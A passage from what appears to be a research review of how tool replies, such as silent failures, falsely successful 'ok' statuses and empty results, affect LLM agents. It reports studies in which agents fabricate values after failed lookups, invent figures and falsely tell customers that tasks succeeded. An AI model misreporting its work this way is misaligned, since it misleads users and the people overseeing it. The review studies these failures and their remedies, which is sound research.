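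To see whether such failures are predictable, Li and colleagues first audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. The descriptions use the OpenAPI format, which lets a publisher declare constraints that a program can check, such as a number range or an enum (a list of the permitted values). Only 15.2% of the parameters had any such constraint, and 7.5% had an enum. Many parameters, such as a person's name, can reasonably take any text, so these low figures are less worrying than the finding that 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose, where no program can enforce it.

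Li and colleagues next sent deliberately flawed calls to live services from 27 vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through a single interface. For each parameter, they made three calls: one without it, one with a valid value and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different date or number format. They then compared the number of results and the first five rows. If the altered call gave the same results as the call without the parameter, the service had ignored the value. If the altered call returned nothing but the valid call returned results, the service had accepted a value it couldn't interpret.

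They scored 219 altered calls. The services interpreted 47 of these correctly. The others split sharply by the type of constraint they broke:

| Where the constraint appears | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In a form that a program can check | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Monid's own validator produced 110 of the 111 errors behind the perfect score in the first row, and those requests never reached the vendors. The score therefore shows that a validator enforces what a schema declares, but not that vendors check their own schemas. An agent that calls a vendor directly may not get the same protection. The result is still encouraging for people who build tools, because they can put a validator in front of a service they don't control.

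The validator's errors were also more useful because each one named the parameter and listed the permitted values, whereas the 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". The validator was less reliable with parameter names. When Li and colleagues sent five services a parameter that didn't exist, one returned an error and four ignored the parameter. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the misspelled-field problem occurs in commercial services.

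### What agents did with the silent failures

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The search tool had a department filter whose description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. None of the models' 88 attempts used an accepted term. When the schema listed the accepted terms as an enum, all 89 attempts did.

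Prose descriptions can also work if they are complete. For two other filters, the description listed every accepted value, and the models got only 9 of 178 calls wrong. The earlier failures came from descriptions that gave an example instead of a list. An incomplete list causes an error that is harder to notice. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible results of the wrong kind.

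In 94 runs, the search ended with zero rows for a question whose true answer was in the millions. The agents tried another value in 11 of these runs (12%) and never found one that worked. One agent went from "information security" to "security" to "infosec", but the service's term was "it". Another removed the filter and got 42,619,384 rows. In 41% of the runs, the agent asserted in its final answer that no such people existed, and in 12% it gave an invented figure.

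The 12% detection rate counts only agents that tried again. It leaves out any agent that doubted the zero but only mentioned this to the user, and most answers contained some hedging. The repair rate of zero is harder to attribute to how it was measured, since an agent can't work out an arbitrary vocabulary from a series of empty results.

Several authors work for Monid, whose service the study used. Monid runs a validator, so it benefits from a finding that validators prevent silent failures. The paper discloses this connection, the audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and the effect of the enum is so large that bias probably doesn't explain it. A bigger limitation here is that the study tested only queries, not writes.

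### Why a silent query matters after a write

The results still matter for writes, because an agent can check a write by running a query. Suppose an agent archives a project and then lists all projects with the status "archived", but the service's term is "closed". If the service returns an empty list, the agent may conclude that the write failed and repeat it. If the service ignores the filter and lists every project, the check will pass even if the write failed. Fetching the project by its ID and reading its status avoids both mistakes.

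Ignoring a malformed filter could also do direct damage, because a bulk deletion would then remove every record instead of only the matching ones. SilentProbe provides no evidence on how often services allow this, though hopefully they are stricter about deletions than about searches.

Agents often reach a service through another layer, such as a wrapper. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that connect language models to scientific databases and software. Its broad definition of silent failure includes any successful call whose result is incomplete or ambiguous when neither the agent nor the user is told. A language model compared each tool's documentation with its wrapper to suggest likely failures, and an agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. Two authors rechecked 198 test cases on 15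 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

That is 46% of the cases, but the tests targeted suspected weaknesses, so it isn't a failure rate for scientific tools in general. Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the failures to the services' APIs and 25 to the wrappers. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, the API of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, returns a field showing which laboratory submissions count toward a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper leaves it out, so the agent can't tell that the field existed.

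These were again mostly lookups, but a wrapper can just as easily remove a row count, a warning header or an ETag from the reply to a write. A service's detailed report of its effects doesn't help the agent if the wrapper reduces it to "success". Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally told the user about explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a wrapper's limits might have cut the results short.

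## How do language models interpret empty, generic or falsely successful replies?

Language models usually handle a reply well when it plainly reports an error. They do much worse when the reply has a success status but lacks what they asked for or contains something wrong. Most experiments use lookups, where a made-up value is easy to tell from a real one. There is less evidence on writes, and it is harder to interpret.

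### Failed lookups marked "ok"

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 lookups that could never succeed. There are eight for each combination of 16 fictional company systems, such as banking or inventory, and eight types of failure. In each lookup, a user asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The harness makes the model call the tool and then returns an unusable result. If the model tries again, it gets the same result, so the only honest answer is that the lookup failed.

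Two of the eight types are signalled failures, in which the envelope (the part of the result that shows whether the call succeeded) has the status "error". In the other six, the status is "ok" but the payload (the part that carries the content) is unusable. For example, a request for a balance might return `{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not stating one. For example, "I am not able to access account balances" is a false reason when the tool's purpose is to look up balances.

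The main results cover the 688 lookups that asked for something within the tool's stated purpose. They exclude the other 336, where the model could truthfully say that the tool didn't provide the information. When the system prompt told the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of its answers were dishonest. The rate was 10.17% with a neutral prompt that left out this instruction.

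| Status | What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, told to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ok | A "redacted" placeholder | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| ok | Unreadable characters | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| ok | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| ok | Data without the field in question | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| ok | No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| ok | A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
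| error | A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| error | A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 86 lookups, so the two zeros in the last column mean that none of 172 answers was dishonest. The six "ok" types in that column average 18.8%, and the 45.3% for redacted values is well above the rest.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation depends on whether the tool signals the failure. The rates do differ sharply between "ok" and "error", but they also vary widely among the six reply types that share the status "ok". The model did worst when some text stood where the value should have been, and much better when the value was visibly missing. The status and the content also changed together, with no lookup combining the status "error" with a redacted placeholder, so the experiment can't show how much the status alone contributed.

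The 45.3% probably also overstates how often a user would believe something false. Repeating the unusable text as the answer counted as fabrication, just like inventing a number, and the published rates combine the two. A user who reads "The current balance is #Zx!!" will suspect a problem, but "$4,182.30" looks normal. The tone of the answers wouldn't have alerted the user either, because only one of 5,111 answers across the experiments gave a value with a warning.

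Empty replies can still mislead an agent, even though the rate for empty results was low (8.1%). An account must have a balance, so the model could infer that "no data" wasn't the answer. In the people-search experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, where zero was a possible answer, agents often took an empty result at face value. Tools often return an empty reply when a write succeeds, so the 8.1% rate doesn't indicate how often an agent misreads an empty reply to a write.

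Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a small model from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Sethi and colleagues tested the prompt's effect on three other models, all small or open-weight. The instruction to use the tool's value raised fabrication in all three, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked it on only 30 answers. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the gap between "ok" and "error" is large enough that a better judge would probably still find it.

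### Making the model declare OK or FAILED

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the system prompt. It required the model to begin its answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to choose FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The addition corrected 92 dishonest answers and made one honest answer dishonest.

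Sethi and colleagues compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure status to declare. The rate was 4.51% when one of these replaced the instruction to use the tool's value, and 6.54% when they added the other to that instruction. They infer that models need a named alternative to answering.

That is plausible, but the winning text also differed by spelling out what counts as a failure, including error messages, missing values, redacted or garbled content, and data in the wrong format. This list closely matches the failures in the test, so some of the improvement may come from the list rather than the status line.

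The addition also worked in other systems, though less well. Sethi and colleagues read the default prompts of nine frameworks that developers use to build agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They added the status line to three of them:

| Framework | Dishonest answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight held-out systems only) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
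| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

A developer can also use the status line for monitoring. More than 99% of the answers with a FAILED status were honest, whereas 45.8% to 49.1% of the answers without a status line contained a fabricated value. A program could therefore withhold any answer that lacks the line.

Every lookup in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result, which a developer would want to know before relying on the instruction.

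The wording is also wrong for writes. It treats an empty result as a failure, so an agent that followed it would report a failure after every successful `mv`. It also wouldn't catch the misspelled address field, because that service returns its usual "ok". An instruction for writes would have to tell the agent to check whether the reply confirms the effect, and include a third status, "unconfirmed".

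### Missing mistakes that the reply reveals

Some false successes contain clues that models often miss. In an early demonstration, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models arithmetic problems along with wrong results from a broken calculator. Each result had a changed digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. They were far less accurate than with no tool at all, so they were failing problems they could have solved themselves.

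A simple warning that the tool could be wrong made the weaker models much more accurate. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, but Gemini 1.5's only from 93% to 95%. All of these models are long out of date, and newer ones may not have the same problem.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 multi-step tasks that use simulated tools for things like travel, shopping and office work. They ran each task without a fault and then with four kinds of fault. An explicit fault returns an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". An implicit fault returns a well-formed reply with something wrong in it, such as a missing field, a contradiction or a physically impossible value. Each can affect only the first call to the tool or every call, which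 gives the four kinds.

An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped and reported the problem when no other route existed. These are the average recovery rates, worked out from the published averages and gaps:

| Which calls fail | Explicit fault | Implicit fault |
|---|---|---|
| The first call only | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The average gap between explicit and implicit faults is 37 percentage points. The first row is more revealing because a single retry fixes the problem in both columns. The agents evidently knew how to retry, so most of the gap must come from failing to notice the fault. In the second row, recovery is hard even when the agent knows about the fault, which limits how large the gap can be.

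Those rates come from runs in which the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail. Without the warning, the agents did considerably worse. The next table gives the share of tasks that four of the models completed when the first call had an implicit fault:

| Model | No fault | Implicit fault, no warning | Implicit fault, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
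| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% |

The first two models could detect many of these faults but didn't look for them by default. The warning made no difference to this measure for MiniMax-M2.7. It included a statement that tools can fail, instructions on what to check, and permission to stop if a step was impossible. As with the status line, it isn't clear which part helped the first two models.

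Increasing model size alone may not solve this. Among the six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only about 5 points in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend, however, because the six models come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

The calculator and ToolMaze tests both measure whether a model notices a visible problem. A negative stock count is suspicious, but a bare "OK" contains no such clue. An agent with a perfect score on ToolMaze could therefore still be wrong about where its files are.

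### False success in customer-service tasks

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* has the largest collection of false reports after writes. It covers 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers and use tools to read and change a company's database. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for typical phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" and no admission of failure or transfer to a human. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with this method 91.5% of the time.

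| Type of task | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of the failed runs. The agents failed about 22% of the airline and retail tasks, so they falsely claimed success in roughly one in ten of all runs.

The telecom figure is remarkably low. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) introduced these tasks, in which the customer also has tools and can act on the same simulated environment. A customer who can see that the problem persists is likely to tell the agent. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success, but offers this only as a hypothesis because there is one such domain and it produced only 15 cases.

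The study can't establish whether the tools' replies caused the high figures in the other two domains, because it didn't compare different replies to the same action. A run can also count as "failed" without containing a failed write. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) says that, in the original version of the benchmark, the final database must match the correct one exactly and the agent must have told the customer certain facts. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same two requirements for the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. An agent could therefore process a return correctly, truthfully say so, and still count as a false success because it forgot to mention the refund amount.

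In other runs, the write may take effect but be incorrect. The airline's policy sets a baggage allowance for each type of customer, but the booking tool doesn't enforce it, so the agent has to work out how many bags the customer should pay for. If the agent gets this wrong, the tool will still make the booking and accurately report success. The agent's false belief is then about the policy, and a more detailed account of the booking might not correct it.

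Some of the failures may be mistakes in the benchmark. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks but leaves the telecom tasks unchanged. If the recorded runs predate the fixes, some of the agents' claims of success were true. This would have inflated the airline and retail figures more than the telecom figure, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

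Some evidence also suggests that the replies were informative. In Yao and colleagues' example conversation, the tool that cancels a reservation returns the reservation with its status changed to "cancelled", which is much more informative than a bare "OK". If the write tools in τ²-bench work the same way, informative replies alone don't prevent false success. This would not be surprising, because an updated record can correct an agent that misjudged a write, but an agent that never attempted the write doesn't receive one.

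Advani also asked five language models to judge whether runs had succeeded. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. When the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, the best score was 0.605. This low score could equally mean that the tools' replies hid the failures or that the replies were accurate and the agents had made the wrong changes.

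### Four possible explanations

An agent might turn a poor reply into a false claim for at least four reasons. More than one can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent takes a success code as proof. | "ok" misleads it whatever else the reply contains. |
| The agent assumes that what it intended is what happened. | It reports the planned effect when the reply omits the actual one. |
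| The prompt pushes the agent to give an answer. | It makes fewer false claims when it has an accepted way to report failure. |
| The agent has the right information but doesn't use it. | It answers correctly when someone asks about the reply directly. |

A success code may make a model less likely to examine the rest of the reply. This would explain why agents in ToolMaze retried after an error but often carried on after an impossible value. But impossible values are also harder to spot than error messages, and no experiment here separates the two explanations. A stronger claim, that models treat a success code as proof that the call worked, fits the results less well and is wrong for lookups. Gemini 2.5 Flash received "ok" with no data and still avoided a dishonest answer about 92% of the time. For many writes, the difference between the two claims hardly matters because the success code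 is the whole reply.

When a reply doesn't show what a write did, the agent may assume that it did what the agent intended. This is the most natural explanation for false beliefs about writes, but it has had the least direct testing. Failed lookups are a poor test because the agent doesn't know the value in advance, whereas before a write it knows exactly what it wants to happen. The best hint in the customer-service runs comes from Qwen3-Max-Thinking. False successes made up 79% of its failures, and Advani found that its written reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. Li's agents also fit this pattern, as they reported completion after duplicating an action.

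An experiment without tools suggests that a model's written plan can outweigh what it sees. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one test, they showed it one position but gave it the beginning of its reasoning about a different one, then forced it to choose a move. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that fit that reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the position shown. If a plan can outweigh a full view of the grid, it could presumably outweigh a one-word reply from a tool, but none of these studies tested this by changing an agent's plan while keeping the reply the same.

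The prompt clearly has some influence on how often the model answers dishonestly. Dishonest answers rose from 10.17% to 14.10% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to use the tool's value, although a more forceful version gave 12.06%. CrewAI's default prompt, which contains the strongest demand for a final answer, had the highest rate at 24.67%, but that figure comes from a different test procedure and isn't directly comparable.

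Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts produced almost no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error. Pressure seems to matter mainly when the tool's reply leaves the model some room to answer. The success of the OK or FAILED line supports this, subject to the reservation about its list of failures. The customer-service runs are evidence against it, because almost half of the failed airline and retail runs ended in a false claim of success, even though agents could transfer the customer to a human and some did.

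Okcu and colleagues provide the clearest examples of information going unused, though only a few. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers separately asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. The question may have made the model look again at something it had ignored, so its answer doesn't prove that it "knew" about the wall when it chose the move. The researchers found a similar pattern in a larger sample, where they tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it correctly answered all six questions about its current situation both before and after the switch.

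The grid experiment used one small model and no tool replies, so on its own it is weak evidence about agents that misreport a write. The status line is better evidence because Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same unusable results with and without the extra instruction, and classified almost all of them correctly when given it. Some answers had a correct FAILED line followed by a false reason for the failure. For lookups, then, the model could often recognize the problem but didn't act on it unless the prompt made it check.

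An agent can overlook information only if the reply contains it, so this explanation doesn't apply to a silent `mv`, which prints nothing.

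## Does more informative feedback make agents succeed more often?

Agents usually succeed more often when feedback shows what an action did or explains why it did nothing. In several experiments, agents given this information completed more tasks from the same set. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the text of the tool's reply, so it is hard to tell how much the text contributed. There is weaker evidence that error messages and warnings help, and some agents did much worse with warnings than without them.

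### SWE-agent's edit command

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding agent with tools designed for a language model. When a shell command prints nothing, the harness sends the model the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." This at least shows that no output was lost.

The edit command is much more informative. The agent gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the tool immediately shows the changed part of the file. The tool also runs a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes such as wrong indentation. If an edit introduces a serious error, the tool discards the edit and returns the error with a before-and-after excerpt.

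Yang and colleagues removed or changed these features one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects:

| Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full version, showing up to 100 lines of a file | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Showing 30 lines of a file | 14.3% |
| Showing the whole file | 12.7% |

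Without the edit command, the agent had to overwrite whole files or use commands like `sed`, which usually print nothing. The 7.7-point drop is consistent with silent edits hurting performance, but the agent also lost a convenient way to change several lines at once. The linter result is also ambiguous, because the linter both reports a bad edit and keeps it out of the file. That difference is only nine bugs, so chance could explain much of it. No experiment tested the "did not produce any output" message on its own.

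The last row is a reason not to return everything. The agent fixed fewer bugs when it saw the whole file than when it saw 100 lines, presumably because most of the extra text was irrelevant.

### Explaining why nothing happened

ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action. An agent that tries to examine a cabinet from across the room gets this reply and may conclude that the cabinet is empty. The reply correctly describes the effect, since the action changed nothing, but it is the same whether the agent is too far away or the object doesn't exist.

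Liu, Lei and colleagues began *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (first posted in May 2025) by changing a single message. The simulator had replied "Nothing happens" when the agent tried to examine something without first going to it. They replaced that reply with a sentence explaining that the agent had to go there first. The success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, rose from 13.4% to 31.3%. This result is unusually clean because the model, tasks and simulator stayed the same.

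Their system, ALIGN, automates the process. One language model analyzes failed runs to identify what the agent misunderstood, and another writes a wrapper around the environment. The wrapper gives the agent rules at the start and adds explanations to uninformative replies. Liu and colleagues removed each part in turn and averaged the results over five ways of running the agent. ScienceWorld is a simulation of simple science experiments.

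| Part removed | Change on ALFWorld | Change on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | −6.72 points | −2.05 points |
| Enriched replies | −31.79 points | −7.84 points |

The enriched replies mattered far more than the rules, probably because each one explained the action the agent had just tried, when it needed the explanation. With the full wrapper, agents also got stuck less often. The share of ALFWorld actions in streaks of two or more invalid actions fell from 80% to 29%.

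Like good error messages, these replies state which condition the agent failed to meet and often which step would meet it. Such detail might give away solutions. Liu and colleagues checked all 312 messages in the final wrappers and found 21 that contained advice on how to do a task, none of them in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld agents were learning how the simulator works, which is legitimate help but goes beyond reporting what changed.

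Stronger models benefited too. With a full wrapper, GPT-4.1's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73.9% to 93.3%. But enriched replies made little difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where removing them lowered the average score by less than half a point. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the ALFWorld wrapper they had developed with the small Qwen model, success rose from 59.0% to 76.9% with one way of running the agent but fell from 53.0% to 43.3% with another. They note that a wrapper may not recognize the way a different model phrases its actions.

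An untested wrapper can also make things worse. In the standard procedure, the models try out each proposed explanation in the environment before adopting it. Without that step, success rose to 22% after one round of changes and then fell to zero after the second. The wrapper is code, so it may have broken the environment as well as given the agent wrong information.

### Letting the agent read the result

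An agent can also learn what its action did by reading the program's state afterward. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, October 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs through code, defines an interface as having observability if the agent can read the state at the same level at which it changes it. The mapping program QGIS often does not meet this standard. One of its commands sets a symbol's angle directly, but no matching command reads the angle, so the agent has to search through the symbol's layers. Another setting had no read command in any of the four releases the study examined.

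ANIS is a system that generates a new set of commands for a program and, where possible, pairs each command that writes a property with one that reads it. One experiment measured the effect of the read commands by instructing the agent not to use them, while leaving all the editing commands available. The logs showed that the agent followed this instruction. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

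| Program | Reading allowed | Reading forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 63.2% | 32.9% |
| Writer (documents) | 89.3% | 69.6% |
| Blender (3D scenes) | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| FreeCAD (engineering models) | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| QGIS (maps) | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| GIMP, Impress, Inkscape (images, slides, drawings) | 75.7%, 66.7%, 83.9% | no change |
| All 368 tasks | 72.3% | 60.3% |

One Blender task was to turn a chair so that it faced a table. When the agent was allowed to read the scene, it looked up the chair's orientation, set the right rotation and checked the saved scene. When it wasn't, it turned the chair by 180° and received a success reply, but the chair ended up 90° off. The reply was accurate because the chair had turned as instructed, but the agent was wrong about which way the chair had faced at first.

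As the example shows, the 12-point drop overstates the value of checking results, because forbidding the read commands also stopped the agent from inspecting the file before it acted. This may explain why the drop was largest in Calc, since many spreadsheet tasks depend on values already in the sheet. The replies to editing commands were the same in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more informative reply, such as one that gives the chair's new angle, would have worked as well as a separate read.

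Reading the state doesn't guarantee a correct report either. In an audit of their other runs, Wu and colleagues found 581 in which the agent reported completion but the saved file failed the test. In 416 of these, the agent had read the file back independently. The agents may have checked the wrong property or misunderstood the task. The audit covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes agents caught in time by reading the file back.

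Documentation was no substitute. When Wu and colleagues gave four models the programs' official manuals, success changed by between −1.9 and +1.4 points.

### Reporting that a command is waiting

The best test of the tool's reply itself involves commands that prompt for input before they act, for example to confirm a deletion. When an agent's harness runs such a command, usually nobody is at the keyboard to answer. If the harness closes the program's input, the program detects that no input is coming and may use a default. If the harness leaves the input open, the program waits until a time limit.

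In *RECEIPT* (November 2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues ran 156 such commands with the input closed. Most failed with an error or didn't need an answer, but 18 (11.5%) exited with code 0 without doing what the command asked. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing, and `rm -i` left the files in place. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally require, including `ssh-keygen`, which created a key with an empty passphrase. Seven of the eight harnesses they tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

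Their tool, Receipt, keeps the input open and uses information from the operating system to check ten times a second what each process is waiting for. If a process has waited for input for one second while printing nothing and doing almost no work, Receipt stops it and returns a short report. The report includes the program's name, the last line it printed (usually the question) and whether Receipt stopped it. It also marks any earlier effects as unverified. The agent can then choose an answer or run the command differently.

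To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks that were identical except that, in the "trap" version, a necessary command asked a question. A script that the agent never saw checked the final state. Five open-weight models attempted 15 traps three times each, for 225 runs per setup:

| Setup | Successes | False successes | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input closed | 153 | 34 | 4.4 |
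| Input left open at a terminal | 158 | 28 | 10.4 |
| Receipt stops the command and gives a one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 7.8 |
| Receipt stops the command and gives the full report | 176 | 9 | 7.9 |

The main result is that false successes fell 73.5%, from 34 to 9. But that comparison changes how the harness handles the input as well as what the agent reads. Comparing the last two setups better isolates the effect of the text, because both detect and stop the waiting command in the same way. They still differed in how they connected the program's output, so Yang and colleagues compared them again with identical connections. The full report then raised successes from 161 to 174 and cut false successes from 20 to 8.

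This is good evidence that more informative text can help, though the success rate rose by only about 6 percentage points and the gain varied by model. Two of the five models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, accounted for 11 of the 13 extra successes. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 39 successes and no false successes with either text.

Three other models, which the paper includes only in its rankings, did slightly worse with the full report than with the one-line notice. Their combined successes fell from 102 to 94 out of 135, and their false successes rose from 6 to 9. These runs had the mismatch in output connections, which may also have affected the results. With the input closed, though, the same three models had only 66 successes and 33 false successes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from stopping the command and telling the agent it was stopped. The value of further detail is less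 certain.

The full report did better in a second harness, Terminus 2, which types the agent's keystrokes into a terminal that stays open. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B attempted 25 traps once each and completed 17 without Receipt, 20 with the notice and all 25 with the full report. In one of the runs without Receipt, the agent had already queued the command `cd ..` when a script prompted it to choose whether to rebuild a database. The terminal sent `cd ..` as the response, and the script rebuilt the database. Receipt holds back such keystrokes until the agent has seen the prompt.

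Yang and colleagues also tried simpler remedies on the same model, with 45 trap runs each:

| Remedy | Successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| None, input closed | 33 | 6 |
| Input closed, plus an instruction to verify the goal before finishing | 35 | 5 |
| Outcome monitor, which warns when a result breaks patterns from earlier runs | 30 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's process inspector in place of Receipt's detector | 35 | 3 |
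| Input open, plus a hint if the output looks like a question after 30 seconds | 41 | 2 |
| Receipt with the full report | 40 | 1 |

The hint worked about as well as Receipt here, but the median run took 109 seconds instead of 51. The instruction to verify barely helped. The monitor's warnings were poorly targeted. Across all five models, it issued at least one warning in 68 of the 225 trap runs and in 57 of the 225 runs where no command displayed a question.

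The traps make waiting commands look more common than they are. Among more than two million shell calls in three public collections of agent runs, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 that waited for input. The same team wrote both the benchmark and the tool, although it finished the detector before writing the last ten traps. Receipt's report describes an effect only in a narrow sense, because the agent learns that the command hasn't finished but still has to find out what the command changed before it stopped.

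### When errors and warnings don't help

Three studies from 2026 found that extra feedback helped little or even did harm. They tested error messages, input formats and warnings about likely failure, so they are only indirect evidence about tool replies that describe what an action did.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, showed six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a conversation that ended with a failed tool call and its error message. The models' most likely next output was the same call, word for word, on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% when the conversation did not include the failure.

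The average combines rates of 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models with rates of 3%, 0% and 0% for the other three. The 0% baseline is partly a result of the design. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so these models wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes on their own.

To find the cause, Gumaan compared the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." Let C be the conversation before the failed call a, and let π be the probability that the model writes a next. The change caused by recording the failure splits into two parts:

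log π(a | C, a, error) − log π(a | C)
= [log π(a | C, a, neutral) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C, a, error) − log π(a | C, a, neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the conversation, and it accounts for 83% of the total. The second is the effect of learning that the call failed. The models were mostly copying the call from the conversation, and the error message did little to prevent this.

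Rewording the error message had little effect. Adding a hint that named the correct argument made no measurable difference, and quoting the failed call in the error made agents slightly more likely to repeat it. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure nearly eliminated word-for-word repetition.

Less repetition didn't mean more success, however. Gumaan let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks:

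| What the model saw after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description in place of the call | 33% | 16% |
| Nothing, because the harness deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |

The model repeated its mistake most often when the failure was deleted, because deletion put it back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The differences in success are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

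Many current agents use far larger models, and in Gumaan's tests the larger model within a family copied less. The ToolMaze agents usually recovered from one-time errors, but repeating the call was the right response to those errors. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that larger models avoid repeating calls that can't work.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (March 2026), Sigdel and Baral reported a pilot on incorrectly formatted tool calls. They gave a model with 0.5 billion parameters eight software troubleshooting tasks. One version described the tools in prose, another stated the same constraints as a formal schema, and a third used the schema and returned detailed errors that named the faulty field.

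The average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 with prose to 3.72 with either schema version, so adding detailed errors did not reduce them further. Calls that were valid but unhelpful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Including the 0.54 prose calls that failed during execution, the total number of bad calls barely changed, from 6.86 with prose to 6.75 with a schema. The schema helped the model make valid calls but not choose more useful ones.

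The model solved no tasks in any version, so Sigdel and Baral are right that comparing success rates can't establish whether better feedback helps. In the people-search experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, listing the accepted terms fixed the filter values in every attempt, but those models could already do the rest of the task, so the two results don't conflict.

The evidence on warnings comes from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, February 2026). A second model, the critic, monitored the agent and predicted whether it would fail. Its predictions were good, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation.

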